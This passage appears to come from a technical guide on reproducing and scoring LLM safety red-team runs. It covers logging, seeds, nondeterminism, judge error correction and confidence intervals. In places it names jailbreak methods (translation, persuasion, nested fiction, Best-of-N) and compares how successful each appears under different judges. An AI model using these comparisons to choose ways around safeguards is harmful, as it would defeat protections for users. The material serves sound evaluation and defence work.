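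Developers should decide before the run how to count blocked requests. PyRIT records "blocked" as an error status, but some blocks are valid results. If the filter is part of the product, it would have protected the user, so the attempt counts as a pass. If the filter belongs to a hosting service that the developer uses only for testing, the attempt provides no evidence about the product. The record should therefore include which filter blocked the request.

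### Retries and corrections

Repeating an attempt after a lost connection is harmless if no response had arrived, but repeating one that already has a response can distort the fail rate. Suppose the judge timed out on ten of the baseline's 20 unsafe responses, and the software sent those prompts to the target again and overwrote the old responses. The baseline's weak prompts fail about half the time, so about five of the new responses would be safe. The log would then show about 15 failures in 500 attempts, or 3%, instead of 20, and the ten original responses would be lost. If a judge fails, the software should have it score the stored response again rather than send the prompt back to the target.

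Inspect can resume a run that stopped early. It writes the resumed run to a new file, leaves the old one unchanged, and reuses the samples that had already finished. Adding the two files together would count those samples twice, but both files have the same task identifier, which makes the overlap easy to find. Reuse depends on stable prompt identifiers. If Inspect numbers the prompts automatically and somebody then shuffles them, number 12 may be a different prompt in the resumed run. UK AISI notes that Inspect detects shuffling only when the tester uses Inspect's own shuffle function, so a developer should give every prompt a permanent identifier.

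People also correct scores, usually after reading a response that the judge scored incorrectly. When somebody edits a score, Inspect keeps the original, records the editor's name and reason, and recalculates the totals. *Every Eval Ever* does not allow changes to the content of an accepted record. Under its proposed rules, a correction is a new record, the old record links to it, and a retracted record stays in place with a flag and a reason. Either method lets a reader reproduce a figure published before the correction.

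A history of edits can also reveal a one-sided review. If reviewers reread only the responses that the judge flagged, their corrections can only lower the fail rate. Overturning four of the baseline's 20 failures would reduce the rate from 4% to 3.2%, but any unsafe responses that the judge missed would stay in the log as passes.

### Analysing a run again

With complete records, a developer can answer new questions about an old run without sending more prompts. A new judge can score the same 500 responses, and an analyst can calculate hit@2 as well as hit@5 or give each topic equal weight.

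The garak tool rebuild_cis recalculates the confidence intervals (ranges that allow for chance) in an existing report. It also works on reports made before garak had intervals, and the analyst can choose a different confidence level, such as 99% instead of 95%. By default the tool writes a new file, but one option overwrites the original. It does not update the HTML version, which the analyst has to regenerate with a second command. Until then, the two versions can show different intervals for the same run.

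No tool can recover data that the testing software did not store. Chouldechova and colleagues ran a repeated-sampling experiment, generating 240,100 responses per model, because the existing logged data was insufficient for their case study. They add that problems with comparability and validity are often infeasible to correct afterwards unless the original testers logged their data in great detail. They also found that papers often define success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from their released code, so even a reader who has the responses may not know how to calculate the published figure.

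The comparison with HELM was more encouraging because both sides had a record for every example. With these records, Batzner and colleagues could distinguish between a test with mismatched examples, one with empty responses, and one on which about 92% of scores agreed, which fits ordinary random variation. A table of averages would have shown only a difference in score for each test. But the researchers could not always identify the cause of a discrepancy, because the records sometimes lacked details of how a server had run the model.

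### Who can read the log, and for how long

A red-team log collects the worst output that testers could get from a model, next to the prompts that produced it. If stolen, a hit log would be more convenient for an attacker than a full log because it leaves out the prompts that didn't work. Most colleagues need only the scores, so the developer can share identifiers, settings and results widely and restrict the prompts and responses to the people who fix failures or check the judges. Inspect's log header suits this because it contains the totals without the samples. Its sample summaries are less suitable because they include the prompts, though they omit the responses.

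UK AISI describes Amazon's S3 cloud storage as more permanent and secure than a local disk. For Microsoft's Azure, it recommends an identity that the cloud service assigns to the machine, so that no password sits in a configuration file. Its example for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, creates a private storage area. UK AISI warns that new logs can overwrite old ones there unless each run has its own folder. Inspect can also publish a browsable copy of the logs on Hugging Face. The publishing and storage paths look similar, so a developer should check which one a script uses.

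Resuming or rescoring a run from an Inspect log executes the code that the log refers to. This is a risk when the log comes from an outside team, because whoever wrote it could have chosen that code. Inspect can display the log without running any of the code, but developers should resume or rescore runs only from logs written by people they trust.

Personal data gets into logs when a tester writes a prompt about a real person, when a model reproduces details from its training data, or when a developer turns a customer's conversation into a regression test. Prompts are easier to clean than responses, because the tester can substitute invented names before a prompt enters the suite. A judge may need to see an actual phone number in a response to decide whether the model leaked one, so the developer can remove the number only after scoring and any checks. Replacing the number with its hash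 is not enough, since anyone can compute the hashes of all possible phone numbers and look for a match.

The full text is useful as long as the model version serves as a baseline or people rely on published figures from the run. After that, the developer can delete the prompts and responses and keep the identifiers, settings and scores. An analyst could still recalculate fail rates, hit@k and intervals, but could not rescore the responses with a new judge. Inspect has an option to leave images out of the log, but a new judge would then lack them from the start.

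Data protection law may require the developer to delete personal details sooner, which conflicts with a rule that records never change. A workable compromise is to remove the text, keep the rest of the record, and note who removed the text, when and why. The developer has to remove it from every copy, because one unsafe response can appear in garak's report, in its hit log and, after an import, in the description of a DefectDojo finding.

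## Repeating a run

An engineer who claims to have reproduced the baseline's 4% fail rate may have scored the 500 saved responses again, sent the 100 prompts to the same target again, or asked another team to rebuild the test from a description. These checks need different resources and rule out different mistakes.

### Rescoring, rerunning and rebuilding

Rescoring needs the saved responses, the judge and the counting rule. If a keyword list flags 20 responses today, the same version of the list has to flag the same 20 next year, so any difference means somebody changed the log or made an arithmetic mistake. A language-model judge may score a few responses differently the second time. Agreement shows that the published figure follows from the saved responses, but it doesn't show whether the target would respond that way again.

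Repeating a run requires access to the same target, prompts and settings. Most responses will be worded differently, so the developer should compare fail rates and lists of weak prompts instead of the response texts. If a second run has 22 failures, mostly on the same eight prompts, the 4% fail rate was not due to chance. But a second run repeats any flaws in the test. For example, a judge that wrongly flags jokes will flag them in both runs.

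Rebuilding a test requires a description detailed enough for a team that has never seen the original software. If the two teams' fail rates agree, the result probably doesn't depend on a bug or an undocumented choice in the first team's code. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of this work on inspect_evals, a public collection of more than 70 tests for the Inspect framework. Volunteers rebuilt many of the tests from research papers. They run leading models on part of each rebuilt test and check that the scores are within 5% of the original. Larger gaps are fairly common because researchers often leave out details such as the temperature or the exact service they used.

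That tolerance doesn't suit a fail rate of 4%. If it means five percentage points, any rate from 0% to 9% counts as a match, including the candidate's 6%. If it means 5% of the original figure, 21 failures would match the baseline's 20 and 22 would not, even though 22 could easily occur by chance. Volunteers often save money by running a random subset, which may be as little as 10% of the data, but this is also risky when failures are rare. Ten random prompts from the developer's suite would miss all eight weak ones 42% of the time. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that subsets can miss rare but important cases.

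### How a rounding error changes a response

Responses can vary even at temperature 0, because rounding slightly changes the logits. Computers store the numbers in these calculations with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer doesn't keep enough digits to record the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When the company added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders, it got 102 different totals.

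The order of the additions changes when the batch size changes. With a large batch, each core can calculate a whole sum for one request. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software may split one sum among several cores and add the parts at the end. This changes the rounding, and therefore the logits, by a tiny amount. Many engineers believe that the order varies because the cores of a graphics processor finish at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines shows that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, and every result was identical down to the last bit.

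Usually the leading token is far enough ahead that this doesn't matter. If two tokens are almost tied, the change can reverse their order, and because each new token depends on the ones before it, the rest of the response can then be quite different. Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". That difference doesn't affect safety, but the same mechanism could change a refusal to compliance when the two are almost equally likely.

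The remedy is software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 responses were identical. The software is slower, though Thinking Machines had not put much work into making it fast. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of variation in SGLang, another program for running models. It also mentions SGLang's cache, which reuses earlier calculations when prompts start with the same text.

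A developer can use such software only on servers it controls. Even there, a different processor or a newer version of the underlying software can change the results, so a run that repeats exactly on one machine may not match a run on another. Without such software, the developer would have to send the same requests in the same batches, which is hard to arrange. By default, UK AISI's Inspect adjusts the number of simultaneous requests during a run, so two runs of the same suite may load the server differently.

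### What a seed can and cannot fix

A seed is the starting point for the software's random numbers, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The seed fixes the random draws but not the token probabilities. In the earlier example with two possible tokens, the refusal had a probability of about 88% at temperature 1. The software can draw a number between 0 and 1 and pick the refusal if the number is below 0.88. If a rounding difference moves that boundary slightly, a draw that falls between the old and new boundaries will pick the other token.

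According to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, developers who want repeatable outputs should send the same seed, keep every other parameter the same, and check the system fingerprint, a code that comes with each response and indicates whether OpenAI has changed its servers' configuration. OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* offers only a "best effort". It says the configuration may change a few times a year and there is a small chance that responses will differ even if everything matches. Microsoft's *reproducible output*, by contrast, describes some variation as "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint are the same. Its sample stories, all generated with seed 42, share some sentences but continue differently.

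Providers may also stop supporting seeds. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reports, in the thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that OpenAI's newer Responses interface has no seed setting and that the older Chat Completions interface marks it as deprecated. This report is not an official announcement, but a test procedure that depends on seeds could stop working if a provider removes them.

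Using the same seed for every attempt on a prompt can distort a test. If the developer used seed 7203 for all five attempts and the server was fully deterministic, all five responses would be the same. The log would contain 500 attempts, but only 100 independent ones, and prompts that fail occasionally would appear to fail always or never. Each of the five attempts should have its own seed, which the developer can record and reuse in the next run.

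### Changes behind the same name

A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a 2025 incident in which three bugs at Anthropic affected Claude Sonnet 4. The interface had not changed, but routing errors affected up to 16% of requests and another fault inserted stray characters into responses. Requesting a dated version, where the provider offers one, protects a test against a planned switch to a newer model, but not against faults like these, which came from the systems around the model.

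Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily distinguish new weights, a new safety policy or a server change from normal randomness. They tested several Claude models through the web interface, which gave them no exact version number and no control over the settings, and ran each of 25 prompts three to five times. On one prompt, Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test, but the next day its function failed a test for safe encoding. They suggest that Anthropic had changed something in its infrastructure. That's possible, but a model whose code fails one time in five will pass four runs in a row 41% of the time, so ordinary variation could also explain the failure.

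A developer that runs its own model can cause the same problem. Somebody may edit the system prompt or update the output filter between two runs, and the fail rate will change even though the model hasn't. Some products insert today's date into the system prompt, so the input is different every day.

Live tools can also change the results of a repeated run. A model that searches the web may find a page on Monday that is gone by Thursday. Testers can save the search results and replay them, but this works only while the model sends the same queries, because a new query has no saved result. A test with replayed tools is therefore better for checking a known failure than for estimating how often the live product fails.

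### How often the label changes

In a December 2025 study, since revised, Larsen estimated how much this variation matters for safety tests. The study took requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and gathered 70,080 responses from four models. On average across the models, the label changed between seeds for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and for 19.4% at temperature 1.

The wording of responses changed far more often than their labels. At temperature 0, 73% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B matched exactly across seeds, compared with 18% for Qwen 2.5 7B. But Qwen's label changed for only 9% of requests, so exact text is a poor test of whether a rerun agrees with the original.

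The size of the effect also depends on how the developer counts partial answers. With all temperatures combined, 24.9% of requests received more than one of the three labels. The share that moved between safe and unsafe was 17.8% when partial answers counted as unsafe and 11.4% when they counted as safe. A developer that uses a two-way score can expect variation closer to these lower figures.

Larsen used two language models as judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and did not check their labels against human judgement. The judges were compared on about 35,000 responses from two of the four models. They agreed on 89%, mostly because both recognised the many refusals. Of the 3,453 responses that at least one judge labelled as full compliance, both judges gave that label to only 1,417 (41%). When Larsen kept only responses on which the judges agreed, the share of requests with changing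 labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The judges probably caused some of the instability, though most of it remained.

When Llama's responses were identical, the judge changed its label in only 0.2% of cases. Larsen takes this as evidence that the changes at temperature 0 come from the model and not the judge. But it shows only that the judge is consistent on identical text. The judge could still give different labels to two responses that say the same thing in slightly different words.

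The finding that a single attempt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts comes from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with all four temperatures pooled. An attempt counts as misclassified if its label differs from the most common of the 20 labels. This measures consistency, because the most common label could be wrong. At a fixed temperature, the abstract gives error rates of 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1, while a table in the results gives 2.3% and 5.8%. The table compares each attempt with a set of only five that includes the attempt itself, which makes agreement look higher.

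The paper's results would also be hard to reproduce. It lists the software versions, processor, batch size and seeds, which is more than most papers do. However, its limitations section names a prompt dataset, BeaverTails, that isn't one of the two in its description of the method. The flip rates in its conclusion, 9.5% and 19.6%, also don't match the averages of the figures in its table. These inconsistencies don't undermine the main finding that labels change, but another team couldn't be sure which figures to reproduce.

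### Testing at temperature 0

Temperature 0 is useful as a control because it removes the largest source of variation, the random choice of tokens. If a prompt gave the same response in all ten runs last week and gives a different response in all ten today, something has probably changed. An engineer can use such runs to check whether a new server behaves like the old one, or to investigate a failure without waiting for random sampling to reproduce it.

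Testing at temperature 0 is a poor substitute for testing the product if the product uses a higher temperature, because it can understate or overstate the fail rate. In the two-token example, the model always refuses at temperature 0, so every attempt would pass, but at temperature 1 about one customer in eight would get the answer. If the answer were slightly more likely than the refusal, every attempt at temperature 0 would fail, although almost half of the customers would get a refusal. In Larsen's study, full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0% of responses, possibly because some responses were less coherent.

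Running at temperature 0 could also reverse the comparison between the developer's two versions. The candidate's 17 weak prompts failed fewer than two times in five on average, so many of them might pass at temperature 0, and the candidate could then look safer than the baseline. The main run should use the product's own settings, and any run at temperature 0 should have its own column in the results.

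### Running the baseline again

Before comparing versions, the developer should fix whatever it can and record what it can't. The table lists the main sources of variation.

| What can vary | How to fix it | What to record otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | A different, reusable seed for each attempt | That the service accepts no seed |
| Batching | Software that adds in a fixed order | Time and number of simultaneous requests |
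| Hardware and software | Same processor type and software versions | The versions used |
| Hosted model | A dated version | Fingerprint, request identifier and time |
| System prompt and filters | A frozen copy of each | Version numbers and any blocked requests |
| Live tools | Saved results | Every query and its result |

When something looks wrong, the developer can use the request identifier to ask the provider about that request. UK AISI's Inspect logs these identifiers for several large providers even if full logging is off, but not for requests sent in batch mode.

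The next step is to run the baseline twice, with nothing deliberately changed, and compare the results. If the baseline's eight weak prompts really fail two or three times in five and the other 92 never fail, two runs of 500 attempts would differ by three or four failures on average. The real variation is probably larger, because five attempts miss many prompts that fail only occasionally. A gap of 15 failures between two baseline runs would suggest that something in the setup had changed. Two runs with exactly 20 failures each would be reassuring, but they could agree by luck, so it is worth adding more runs when the suite is used again.

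If the second run starts immediately after the first, any differences come mainly from the random choice of tokens. Running it a few days later also captures changes in server load, filters and hosted services, and is closer to the conditions under which the developer will compare versions.

The developer should include the baseline in every new run instead of relying on its old score. Suppose the old score is 4%, the candidate gets 6%, and a fresh run of the baseline also gets 6%. Using the old score, the developer would blame the candidate for a change that affected both versions. To find the cause, the developer can rescore the old baseline responses with the current judge. If their score rises to 6%, the judge has changed. If it stays at 4%, the cause is more likely to be in the target or in the software that sends the prompts.

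Running both versions doubles the number of requests from 500 to 1,000, but it provides the matched results that a paired test needs. It's best to send each prompt to both versions back to back, choosing at random which goes first. If the developer ran the whole baseline in the morning and the whole candidate in the afternoon, a filter update at noon would look like a difference between the models.

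Once a provider withdraws an old model version, the developer can no longer rerun it and can only rescore the saved responses. The developer should therefore run the outgoing baseline alongside its replacement at least once while both are available.

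## Checking the judge

Repeating a run won't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. The developer can find such mistakes only by having people label some of the responses and comparing their labels with the judge's. In the example, a judge with fairly low error rates could have flagged 15 of the baseline's 20 failures by mistake.

### Four kinds of judge

A keyword list takes almost no compute and always gives the same text the same score, but it only matches words. A list of refusal phrases therefore flags jokes, gibberish and refusals in unfamiliar wording as failures, and passes a response that apologises first and then does what the user asked.

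A classifier trained on labelled examples is less reliable on text that doesn't resemble them. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, found that Meta's classifier LlamaGuard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A judge built on a GPT model raised far fewer false alarms but matched human judgments less often overall. For two of the models tested, the success rates from two newer judges differed by about 30%.

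A language model with a rubric (written scoring instructions) can assess whether an answer would help anyone. In *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), judges of this kind recognised refusals well but overrated answers that promised help without giving it, such as one that announced a step-by-step guide and then stopped. The rubric can also bias the result. The StrongREJECT instructions tell the judge to choose the higher score when unsure, which makes borderline answers more likely to count as failures. Accuracy also varies by topic. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models were poor at spotting unsafe financial advice and better at spotting violent content.

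Human labellers are slow and expensive, and like software, they need a definition of harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, human labellers marked a response as harmful if it went along with the request, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A developer who counts only usable help would label some of the same responses as safe. The researchers checked 90 of the outside labellers' assignments and found 95% agreement. That is good, but a 5% error rate is large if only 1% of responses are really unsafe, so a second person should check at least every response the first one calls unsafe.

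### When judges disagree

Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks in an October 2026 study and found that the choice of judge could move an attack from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The table gives success rates for three of the attacks over 150 cases (50 requests to each of three models).

| Attack | Keyword list | Classifier | Language model with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
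| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Layers of fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |

Translation was the most successful attack according to the keyword list and the classifier, and the least successful according to the rubric. Reading the responses explained much of the gap. Of 50 final responses from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English. They contained no refusal, so they passed the keyword test for a successful attack, but they didn't answer the request. The classifier flagged 40 of the same 50 responses, so at least 21 of those it flagged were only translations.

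Disagreement alone would not have shown which judge was right, because judges may define failure differently or make different mistakes in applying the same definition. The classifier flagged far more translations than the rubric judge but far fewer fictional stories, so neither of the two is simply stricter. The manual check is evidence against the keyword list and the classifier on those 31 responses, but it doesn't prove that the rubric judge was right about the other 19. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the rubric judge. They also used the same model to guide some of the attacks, which could favour prompts whose responses it tends to flag.

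Agreement between judges is weak evidence too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* draws on 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four safety judges were right only slightly more often than chance. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and still contradicted the human labels, and averaging their scores didn't help. However, people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. The figures therefore describe accuracy on difficult cases, not over a whole run.

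Similar totals can also hide mistakes. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people labelled 136 of 300 responses as unsafe and GPT-4o labelled 150. They may have disagreed on only 14 responses, or on many more if GPT-4o's false alarms and missed failures partly cancelled out. A developer needs to compare the labels response by response to find out how many.

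### From the observed rate to the true rate

Two figures describe a judge's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake. Let r be the true fail rate, meaning the share of responses that are unsafe by the developer's own definition. The judge correctly flags a share TPR × r of all responses. The remaining 1 − r are safe, and the judge wrongly flags FPR × (1 − r). The observed fail rate is the sum:

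$$\text{observed rate} = \text{TPR}\times r + \text{FPR}\times(1-r)$$

Solving for r gives the corrected rate:

$$r = \frac{\text{observed rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes the judge does better than guessing, meaning its TPR is higher than its FPR.

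Suppose the developer's judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. The baseline's corrected rate is (0.04 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 1.1%, and the candidate's is 3.4%. The last column shows what happens if the judge wrongly flags 5% of the candidate's safe responses instead of 3%.

| | Baseline | Candidate | Candidate, if FPR is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed fail rate | 4% | 6% | 6% |
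| False positive rate | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Corrected fail rate | 1.1% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Real failures among those flagged | About 5 of 20 | About 16 of 30 | About 5 of 30 |

If the judge has the same error rates on both versions, the correction makes the regression look worse, with the candidate failing three times as often as the baseline instead of one and a half times. If the judge's false alarm rate is two percentage points higher on the candidate than on the baseline, the regression nearly disappears.

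### Why false alarms dominate

At a true fail rate of 1.1%, almost 99% of responses are safe. The judge wrongly flags 3% of these, about 15 responses, and correctly flags 90% of the unsafe ones, only about five. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the true fail rate at which the two kinds of error balance in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For the developer's judge, it is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.10), or 23%. The judge overstates the fail rate on average below that point and understates it above.

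A judge can therefore score well on a benchmark and badly on a release test. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* ranks the scanner's detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that are real failures) with recall (another name for the TPR). It rates any F1 above 0.8 as excellent. Its sample metrics file shows a detector with an F1 of 0.85, a recall of 0.90 and a recall of 0.75 on safe responses, which means an FPR of 25%. Those figures imply that the test set had roughly as many safe responses as unsafe ones. On the developer's baseline, this detector would flag about 26% of responses, and only one flag in 25 would be correct. Developers should look up the two error rates instead of the F1 score.

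False alarms also add up over repeated attempts. If they are independent, an FPR of 3% makes 14% of safe prompts look broken after five attempts and 78% after 50. *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows the effect on Best-of-N, an attack that sends many slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the most harmful-looking response. In one comparison it had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. (That correction removes false alarms but can't add missed failures, since nobody had labelled the responses that passed.)

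A judge's mistakes are often not independent. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that one judge's false positives clustered by prompt, and that on the 20 hardest prompts almost all of the successes it flagged were false. The baseline's results would fit this pattern, because all 20 of its failures came from eight prompts, while 15 false alarms scattered at random would have hit about 14. If most of those failures are false, the judge is probably misreading the same few prompts repeatedly, and rewording those prompts or the rubric might fix it.

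Missed failures matter more when the judge has a low TPR. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that checked AI agents handling transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known types of defect. In one test it reported no defects. With a TPR of 20% and no false alarms, an observed rate of 1% would mean a true rate of 5%, and an observed rate of zero would reveal little about the true rate. The paper warns against using its own figure for this correction, because the figure is recall per type of defect, while the reported rate counts individual turns of a conversation. A developer who reports a fail rate per response needs the judge's error rates per response too.

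### A judge that errs more on one model

The candidate's 5% FPR is plausible. A new version may, for example, explain its refusals at greater length and mention the dangerous subject several times. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for harm, but rarely made that mistake with other models. They also cite evidence that language model judges favour their own output.

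A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still make equal fail rates look different, because the mix of missed failures and false positives can differ between them. In a worked example, Chouldechova and colleagues take two systems that each fail half the time and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The expected observed fail rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures with an FPR of 16%, and 90% of the second's with an FPR of 30%.

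A difference of this kind can also hide a real change. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows this with simulated data for two versions of a feedback tool, one of which gives plainer, shorter answers. The judge prefers long answers and scores the plain version 0.08 points lower out of 25, which looks like a tie. After a correction based on 15 hand-labelled answers per version, the plain version is ahead by 1.43 points. The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.83 on a standard measure, which most people would have found reassuring.

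The developer therefore can't measure the judge's errors on the baseline and assume they apply to the candidate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set of hand labels across models depends on this assumption. The labelled set may contain a larger share of unsafe responses than the run does, because the TPR and FPR are calculated separately for unsafe and safe responses. But the judge's TPR and FPR must be the same on both sets.

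### Labelling a sample by hand

The labelled sample needs both flagged and passed responses from each version. The example has only 50 flagged responses, so the developer can have people read all of them and count the real failures instead of estimating them. The readers shouldn't know which version produced a response or whether the judge flagged it.

Suppose the readers find that 15 of the baseline's 20 flagged responses are safe, and that a random 100 of its 480 passes are all safe too. Each pass in the sample stands for 4.8 passes in the run, so the run has an estimated 15 + 480 = 495 safe responses, and the estimated FPR is 15/495, or 3%. Dividing the 15 false alarms by the 115 safe responses the readers saw would give 13%, which is far too high because they read every flagged response but only about a fifth of the passes.

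The same weighting makes the TPR very sensitive to a single missed failure in the sample. If one of the 100 sampled passes were unsafe, it would count as about five missed failures, as many as the judge caught. The TPR would fall from 100% to about 51%, and the baseline's corrected fail rate would rise from 1% to 2%. Developers can get a steadier TPR by adding known failures from earlier versions, though these may be easier to recognise than new ones.

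Arawjo recommends labelling a completely random sample of responses, with at least 30 per version and never fewer than 15. Random sampling avoids the weighting problem, but 30 is too few for rare failures. A random sample of 30 baseline responses would contain no real failure about 70% of the time. The advice is better suited to general comparisons, where good and bad answers are both common, than to a safety suite.

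Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and each attack method. A regression suite would therefore report a TPR and an FPR for every combination of version and probe, with the number of labels used to estimate each rate. With ten probes and two versions, even 30 labels per combination would require 600 labels. A developer who can't collect that many should concentrate on the probes with the most flagged responses and state which error rates come from pooled labels.

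The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations with a strongly biased judge, agreement with people was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. About 37% of tests on the uncorrected scores still found a difference that didn't exist, instead of the intended 5%. A judge that matches people on every response in a sample of 30 may still make mistakes on others. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to such a sample, one false alarm and one missed failure, and disclosing them.

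### Carrying the error into the interval

The corrected rate is less certain than the observed one because the TPR and FPR are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance, written here for fail rates. In it, p is the observed rate over n responses, r is the corrected rate, and the hand-labelled set contains m₀ safe and m₁ unsafe responses:

$$\text{Var}(r) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-r)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + r^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

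The numerator adds the chance variation in the run to the uncertainties about false alarms and missed failures. The denominator makes the interval wider when the judge is poor. Halving the gap between TPR and FPR doubles the interval's width.

Suppose the developer's error rates came from 200 safe and 50 unsafe labelled responses. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 4.5% for the baseline and from 0% to 7.1% for the candidate. About two thirds of the baseline's variance comes from the 200 safe labels and almost none from the 50 unsafe ones, because r² is tiny. Most extra labels should therefore go to safe responses. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten labels of each kind to decide how to divide the rest.

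The formula treats the 500 responses as independent, but five attempts on the same prompt are not. A simulation can handle both problems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, used a judge that had correctly matched 61 of 70 similar pairs of comments and rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew a new random sample of papers and new error rates consistent with those counts, then applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. A developer can do the same with prompts in place of papers, keeping all five attempts on a prompt together.

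garak includes a detector's error rates in its intervals when it has them and otherwise assumes that the detector is perfect. Not every detector has been through an evaluation, and language models supplied some of the labels for those that have. The available rates also come from garak's own test sets, so they may not fit the developer's model.

If the observed rate is lower than the FPR, the corrected rate is negative. For example, an FPR of 5% on the baseline would give a corrected rate of −1.2%. The usual practice is to report zero, but the developer should also check whether the labelled responses resemble the ones in the run.

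### Freezing and replacing the judge

The developer should set the judge's model version, instructions, settings and cut-off before the run and not change them afterwards. Arawjo adds that the responses used to tune a judge must be separate from those used to measure its errors, and that even small changes to the instructions after reading disagreements count as tuning. For example, if someone notices that the judge flags jokes and edits the rubric until it stops, the old sample will make the new judge look better than it is, so the developer needs a fresh sample.

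A hosted judge can change without notice, just as a hosted target can. To detect this, the developer can keep a fixed set of hand-labelled responses and have the judge score them before every run. If the scores shift by more than the judge's usual variation, something in the judging has changed, because the responses are the same each time.

The developer will eventually want a better judge. If a new one still caught 90% of failures but wrongly flagged only 1% of safe responses from either version, the candidate's observed fail rate would be about 4.1%. The regression would seem to have disappeared when compared with the baseline's old score of 4%, although the candidate's behaviour is the same. Rescoring the baseline's saved responses with the new judge would give about 2%, making the gap visible again.

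When the judge changes, the developer should rescore the saved responses from every version it still compares. The old scores should stay in the log, marked with the judge that produced them. If the developer has already deleted a version's responses, that version's fail rate can't go on the same chart as the new ones.

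## Putting an interval on a fail rate

Even with a perfect judge, the developer would be unsure of the true fail rate, because a run contains only some of the responses the model could give. In garak's sample run, for example, a keyword list flagged three of GPT-2's 20 outputs, or 15%. Another 20 outputs from the same model could easily have included one or five flagged outputs instead.

A confidence interval allows for this kind of chance. The usual 95% means that, over many runs, 95% of the intervals the method produces should contain the true rate. It does not describe any single interval. Evaluators rarely report confidence intervals. Arawjo cites a count of more than 400 papers on benchmarks in which only 16% reported any statistics.

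### Three failures in 20 attempts

The textbook method, called the normal interval, starts from the standard error, which is the typical distance between the fail rate in a run and the true rate. For n independent attempts with an observed fail rate of p, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. With three failures in 20 attempts, the standard error is 8.0 percentage points, so the interval runs from about −0.6% to 30.6%.

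A fail rate can't be negative. The method goes wrong because it assumes that the fail rates from repeated runs would form a symmetrical bell curve around the true rate, which they don't when the true rate is near zero. It also calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which may be far from the true rate. Even with 500 attempts, the lower limit is negative whenever there are one, two or three failures.

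The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, keeps every true rate r that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, but calculates the standard error from r instead of p. If the true rate were 36%, the standard error would be 10.7 points, and an observed rate of 15% would be just 1.96 standard errors too low. If the true rate were 5.2%, the standard error would be only 5.0 points, and 15% would be 1.96 standard errors too high. The interval therefore runs from 5.2% to 36.0%. Solving for both limits at once gives the formula, with z = 1.96:

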